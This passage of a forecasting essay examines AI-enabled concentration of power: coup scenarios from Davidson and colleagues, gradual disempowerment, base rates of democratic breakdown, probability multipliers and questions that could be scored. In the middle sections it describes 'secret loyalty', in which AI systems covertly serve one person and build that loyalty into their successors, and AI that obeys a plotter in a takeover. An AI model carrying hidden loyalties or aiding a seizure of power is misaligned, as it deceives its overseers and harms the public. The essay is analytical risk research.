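The one-tenth figure is invented, but there is some evidence that the effect is real. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. People can learn quickly from tornado warnings because they are frequent and local, so the effect may be weaker for political warnings.

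Stating the probability should help. If someone gives each of twenty events a 5% chance and one happens, anyone can check that their record is good. If they had instead warned each time that "this could be the end of democracy," they would look wrong nineteen times.

The administration's own warnings about fraud show how differently two audiences can respond to false alarms. The administration alleged that thousands of noncitizens were on Nevada's voter rolls, but the state's review reduced the number to zero. In a similar case in California, a government lawyer admitted that the list of suspected noncitizens had a high error rate. The administration avoided endorsing the list when it took that case to the Supreme Court, which rejected its application within a day with no noted dissents.

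Republican voters moved the other way. In February 2025, half of them told Bright Line Watch that American elections were mostly or fully free of pervasive fraud and manipulation. By July 2026, after more than a year of unsupported claims from the president, a quarter said so.

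## What the record implies for forecasting AI-enabled concentration of power

AI-enabled concentration of power means that a small group gains or keeps control of a state or society because AI does work that once needed many people's cooperation. Nobody has yet used AI to take over a state, so people who expect this to happen have no past cases to count. The base rates for democratic breakdown come from a time when every soldier, police officer and tax collector was human and could refuse an order.

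### Sudden and gradual scenarios

One of the most detailed accounts of a sudden takeover is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 through Forethought, a research institute. In its scenarios, people use obedient AI to seize power, so the danger doesn't depend on AI turning against humans. Davidson explained the argument in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

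One of the three routes the report describes is "singular loyalty", in which AI systems openly obey one person, most likely the head of state. A president could have a robot army built, insist as commander-in-chief that it follow presidential instructions, and later use it to put down protests. Davidson isn't sure this would break American law, because nobody has legislated for such an army.

An AI system with a "secret loyalty" seems to work normally but secretly serves somebody's interests. The head of an AI company might train its systems this way. If AI systems did most of the company's research, they could build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which might end up running military equipment.

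With "exclusive access", a small group has much better AI than anyone else and uses it for political strategy, propaganda or cyberattacks.

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds some slower routes. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less financial reason to look after its voters. People might also come to rely on AI advisers that favoured the companies that built them. In the article's hypothetical example, one company's executives steer a government council through thousands of small recommendations, without needing to seize power.

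*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and co-authors, goes further and describes a scenario without plotters. In it, humans gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work, even without any single breakthrough in what AI can do. That may be as bad as a coup, but it is a different event. It counts as a concentration of power only if some group of people ends up in control, and in this scenario perhaps nobody does.

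*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a narrower case, in which officials still sign the decisions but the computer systems they depend on determine which decisions are possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an extreme concentration of power isn't necessarily permanent, so any forecast of permanent control has to explain why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail.

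These differences matter for scoring because a coup, unlike a gradual loss of influence, has a date. A forecaster who gives one probability for "AI-enabled concentration of power" could mean either.

### Who has published a probability

Tom Davidson gave the clearest number in a July 2025 interview for Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, compared with around a 2% chance of a coup based on existing political trends, ignoring AI. Asked about the next five years, Davidson said there was some risk but gave no figure.

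Davidson guesses that the chance of a takeover over 30 years is 2% without AI and 10% with it. At a constant hazard, those are about 0.07% and 0.35% a year. Treisman's model implies a hazard of 1 in 3,000 a year, or about 1% over 30 years, so Davidson's 10% is about ten times as high. A factor of five comes from the effect Davidson expects from AI, and a factor of two from Davidson's higher estimate of the risk without it.

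But Davidson thinks the danger would probably arise and be settled within about four years once AI became powerful enough, so the hazard would not be constant. If the whole 10% fell in one four-year period, the hazard would be 2.6% a year, or about 78 times Treisman's figure. Treisman judged Germany in 1932 to be riskier than the United States in 2016 by about the same ratio. Uneventful years before that period would give us almost no evidence about whether the 10% was right.

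Metaculus has a related question, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In late 2025, 59 forecasters put the chance at 6%. We can infer little about coups from this figure, because a company could have weapons without wanting to govern, and a president with a loyal robot army could seize power without the company being a military power.

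80,000 Hours gives no numerical probability for AI-enabled concentration of power. It considers the probability high enough to be very concerning but far from certain, which could mean anything from 2% to 50%.

These views come from very few people. 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people working on the problem, and a LessWrong post, *Extreme power concentration*, names only three organisations. People who study a danger tend to have been worried about it already, as Little suggested of political scientists. Davidson also gave the 10% figure in speech and presented it as a guess.

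Publishing a forecast may also change the odds that it comes true. Davidson hopes that people who know about the danger will keep one another in check, which would make the warning self-defeating. 80,000 Hours worries that publicity could instead give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which each group tries to seize power before its rivals do.

### Does the old rate still apply?

The argument against using history goes like this:

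1. Anyone who wanted to take over a state has needed many other people to cooperate.
2. That need has kept takeovers rare, at least in rich and old democracies.
3. AI could remove the need.
4. Once it does, the old rate will no longer apply.

Takeovers need cooperation, but less of it than most people think. Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* for this point. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so in a crisis each tries to join the side that is going to win. The plotters therefore have to convince each part of the army that the rest has already accepted them, which is why they capture radio stations. One common trick is to gather the senior generals, announce that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait for nobody to object.

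Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could be enough to succeed this way if the rest did nothing. Afterwards the new rulers need wider cooperation to run the country, and they don't always get it. In Ghana, Davidson says, the military rulers faced such widespread discontent that they eventually gave way to a more democratic government.

A coup needs active help from a few people and passive acceptance from many, and AI might supply both. Davidson thinks a coup would succeed if 10% of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% were instructed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that keeps military AI out of politics would guarantee the passivity that plotters used to have to arrange, even if it were intended as a safeguard.

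The weakest part of the usual argument is the claim that the need for cooperation kept the rate of democratic breakdown low. Plotters needed soldiers in poor countries too, yet the poorest democracies in Przeworski and Limongi's data broke down at a rate of 12.5% a year. Something else must separate rich democracies from poor ones, possibly how willing people are to cooperate with a takeover. Davidson says that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too. In Brazil in 2022, two commanders refused to go along with the president's plan.

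If soldiers' reluctance to join a coup is the main protection against one, AI would change the odds most in the countries that now look safest, because that is where it could replace the most soldiers who would have refused.

Przeworski and Limongi's explanation was partly that people in rich countries have more to lose from a destructive fight. That protection against breakdown may weaken as well. If machines did most of the work, a general strike wouldn't harm the new rulers much, and a quick takeover by robots might destroy little. The other half of their explanation, that extra income matters less to people who are already well off, would still hold. None of this can be tested on past data, because Treisman's models have no variable for how much cooperation a takeover needed.

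**AI could remove a leader's need for officials and soldiers.** Davidson thinks the big change comes only when AI can replace people completely, because until then a leader still depends on officials and soldiers. The change is probably furthest along in surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of watching a population, but adds that AI doesn't create authoritarian practices. A government that once needed many informers and clerks may now need far fewer.

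Armies will take longer to automate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will inevitably conclude that AI should replace human operators, because it is faster and may be cheaper, and because refusing would look irresponsible while rivals went ahead. It also raises the question of whether military AI can allow for the kind of disobedience human soldiers are capable of. Davidson doesn't rule out a coup using today's more limited drones, but the ordinary army might then retake control unless something else, such as a president's support, held it back.

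One objection is that rulers who rely on AI would still need cooperation, but from different people. The political scientist Milan Svolik has argued that rulers both need and fear their armies, because an army strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove one. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies this argument to AI, which strengthens the state but leaves its ruler dependent on the AI systems and the companies that supply them. A president with a robot army would still need people to keep it running. These could be a few hundred engineers instead of a million soldiers. That is a much smaller group to win over, but the engineers could also refuse or make demands.

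The paper also looks at counterbalancing, the old practice of dividing armed force among rival organisations so that none can seize power alone. The digital version works only if no single group can block every way of regaining control. Suppose a country has three ways to stop a rogue military system: an army shutdown code, a court order to the company that hosts it, and a backup system under the legislature. If all three run in one company's data centres, that company can block them all, even though they look independent.

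80,000 Hours points out that people seeking power may also hesitate to depend on AI if they doubt that it reliably does what its users want, because it could act against them.

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, the old rate of democratic breakdown no longer applies, but the new rate could be lower. Davidson thinks that AI systems programmed to follow the law and preserve the balance of power could make democracies much safer than they are now, because the systems' commitment to democracy wouldn't fade. He thinks a takeover would then be nearly impossible unless most people wanted it. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk depends on whom the systems obey, which people will decide as they build and buy them.

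Some critics expect institutions to adapt before then. 80,000 Hours accepts that people who hold power now, including voters, will try hard to keep it if they can see what is happening. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that AI might strengthen institutions by improving record-keeping and coordination and reducing corruption, depending on whether it helps human overseers or replaces them. In the United States, courts stopped most attempted changes to voting rules before the 2026 midterms, but V-Dem's measure of how well Congress constrains the president fell by more than a quarter in 2025. Court orders also work only because officials carry them out, so the argument that institutions will adapt partly assumes the human cooperation that is in question.

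The other difficulty is that if the danger came and went within four years, as Davidson expects, there might be no presidential election in that time.

Another reply is that rivals will have AI too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting a gap of only about six months between specialised forecasting systems and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. If other abilities spread as fast, exclusive access would be hard to keep. But this reply doesn't answer the worry about singular loyalty. A president with an obedient robot army doesn't need better AI than the opposition, because the opposition has no army.

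*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for all assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. The cooperation argument relies on the same assumption, though a delay would only postpone the problem.

The argument is a good reason to stop relying on the historical rate once AI can replace most soldiers and officials. Until then, the historical rate is still the best starting point, with some allowance for better surveillance. The argument doesn't show how much the rate would change.

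### Multiplying a very small number

Since nobody can measure the size of the change, a forecaster has to assume it. Take Treisman's hazard for the United States, 1 in 3,000 a year, and suppose that AI multiplies it by the same factor every year:

| AI multiplies the hazard by | Yearly hazard | Over ten years | Over thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 3% | 10% |
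| 100 | 3.3% | 29% | 64% |

People who agree on the arithmetic can still reach estimates for the next ten years that differ by a factor of nearly 100. The difference comes entirely from the values in the left-hand column, for which there are no data.

Historical comparisons can at least show what a multiplier means. A factor of 100 would put the United States somewhere between Treisman's estimates for Germany in 1932 and Chile in 1972. A forecaster who chooses 100 should be able to explain why the country would be in as much danger as Germany was just before Hitler took power, every year for a decade, and one who chooses 1 should be able to explain why replacing soldiers with machines would make no difference.

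A forecaster who isn't sure how much the risk will change can assign a probability to each possibility. Giving 70% to no change, 25% to a tenfold increase and 5% to a hundredfold increase produces a ten-year risk of 2.5%. More than half of that risk comes from the hundredfold increase, which the forecaster thinks is least likely.

The starting rate is also uncertain. The record of rich democracies is compatible with a rate as high as 0.3% a year. Ten times that rate would give a 26% chance of breakdown over ten years, nearly as much as the bottom row of the table.

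### Too gloomy about harm, too cautious about AI

The forecasting record contains two large errors that bear on this question, and they point in opposite directions.

Specialists tend to overestimate the chance of harmful events, as Bright Line Watch's experts did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the study of threats to humanity that Little mentioned, in which specialists and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. If specialists in AI risk are as pessimistic as political scientists, estimates like Davidson's are probably too high.

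The other error is about how fast AI improves. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
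| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says a forecaster would have done pretty well by expecting whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

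These results weaken the case for trusting superforecasters over specialists on AI-enabled takeovers. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, and people who expected little change did well on many of those questions. Superforecasters also give lower estimates of the danger, perhaps partly because they expect AI to progress more slowly.

Underestimating AI and overestimating harm can partly offset each other in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI can replace most soldiers and officials within ten years, and a 10% chance of a takeover if it can. The combined estimate is 2%. If the forecaster has underestimated AI and the 20% should be 50%, the estimate rises to 5%. If the forecaster has also been as pessimistic about harm as Bright Line Watch's experts, whose probabilities were about twice the actual rate, the 10% should be 5%, and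 the estimate falls to 2.5%. Correcting only for pessimism would have given 1%.

In this example the two corrections nearly cancel out, but that is because of the numbers I chose for it.

 Other reasonable numbers would leave the estimate well above or well below 2%.

Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. A takeover depends on armies and ministries adopting AI, which may happen more slowly than the test scores suggest. Davidson thinks AI is much better at coding and research than at controlling robots, so forecasts about robot soldiers may not underestimate progress as much as forecasts about maths did.

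### Forecasts that reached 25 years ahead

The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead come closest to testing prediction over Davidson's time scale, although only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. On the spread of nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057 (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On border changes, the two groups scored about the same, with 0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for the others.

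Nuclear programmes leave traces such as reactors and test sites, which may be why specialists did better on them. Military automation leaves traces too, in budgets and contracts, so specialists may have an advantage in forecasting when it will arrive. The question of whether somebody will then try to seize power is probably more like the border questions.

The forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but their forecasts of border changes were, if anything, too low. A researcher therefore can't measure pessimism on one subject and subtract the same amount on another. Little fitted the correction to 69 American events, most of them a few months or years away, and nobody has shown that it works for AI. Extending the log-odds line through Little's two published adjustments would turn Davidson's 10% into about 0.4%, but no evidence supports that figure. The correction also doesn't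 show whether the starting point of 2% or the factor of five for AI is too high.

The study's questions about nuclear war are an even closer parallel, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Specialists in proliferation gave lower probabilities than the others of a nuclear war in the next 10 and 25 years, and none happened in either period. But the two groups gave almost the same probability for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't help with the long-run question.

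Tetlock and colleagues warn that the best forecasters will look worst after a disaster that experts had dismissed. For extreme risks, they recommend logarithmic scoring, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(p) when an event they assigned probability p happens. If a takeover happened within ten years, the forecasters who had said 0.3% and 3% would get nearly equal Brier scores of 0.99 and 0.94, but logarithmic scores of 5.8 and 3.5. The one who had said 29% would get a logarithmic score of 1.2, and a forecaster who had said 0% would get an infinitely bad one.

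The answer scale also matters. Participants had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and 65% of their answers were 0%. Two of the three ten-year estimates in the multiplier table would round to the same number on that scale.

The researchers acknowledge that these are small samples from an easy period, but one result probably carries over. Averaging many people's forecasts helped at every time horizon, and most at 25 years. However, averaging only removes errors that differ between people, so it can't correct a shared error like the one most forecasters of AI progress made.

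AI forecasters might add some independent judgment. Alexander reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how well they do on conditional ones, such as what would happen if a government automated its army. Most of the important questions about AI and power are conditional.

### Questions that could be scored sooner

The need for clear wording should apply fully to forecasts of AI-enabled concentration of power, and may be even greater there. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047 and a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations by 2116, a gap of 69 years between two descriptions that sound alike. "Will AI lead to an extreme concentration of power?" fails the "clairvoyance test" used by Tetlock and colleagues, because somebody who could see the future would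 still have to ask what the question meant.

Davidson suggests watching, among other things, the gap between leading AI systems and the rest, the automation of armies and governments, and how much outsiders know about the use of dangerous capabilities. The four questions below turn some of these into events that a forecasting platform could resolve within a few years. One is about a good outcome, so that the results will show which forecasters are pessimistic about everything.

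| Question | Who decides | What a Yes would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January 2029, will the United States enact a law requiring armed AI systems to refuse clearly unlawful orders? | The text of the law | Lower risk from singular loyalty |
| Before 1 January 2030, will a G20 government field a unit with at least 100 armed ground robots and no more than ten human soldiers? | Official budget, audit or defence documents | Armies need less human cooperation |
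| Before 1 January 2028, will an outside evaluator report that a company has used a model internally for six months that can complete tasks at least four times as long as the best public model can? | The evaluator's published report, using the 80% success rate | Higher risk from exclusive access |
| Before 1 January 2029, will a court, a government agency or the developer confirm that somebody deliberately trained an AI system in use to serve a person or group in secret? | The published finding | Secret loyalty is a practical danger |

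A platform should wait until each question's deadline to score it, to avoid the early bias towards Yes. It could also ask AI forecasters to look for past events that already meet a question's criteria, since AI forecasters found two that the crowd had missed in the Metaculus index.

The question about secret training is the hardest to interpret, because a No could mean either that nobody had tried it or that nobody had been caught. A Yes would show that somebody had tried it and that investigators could find it.
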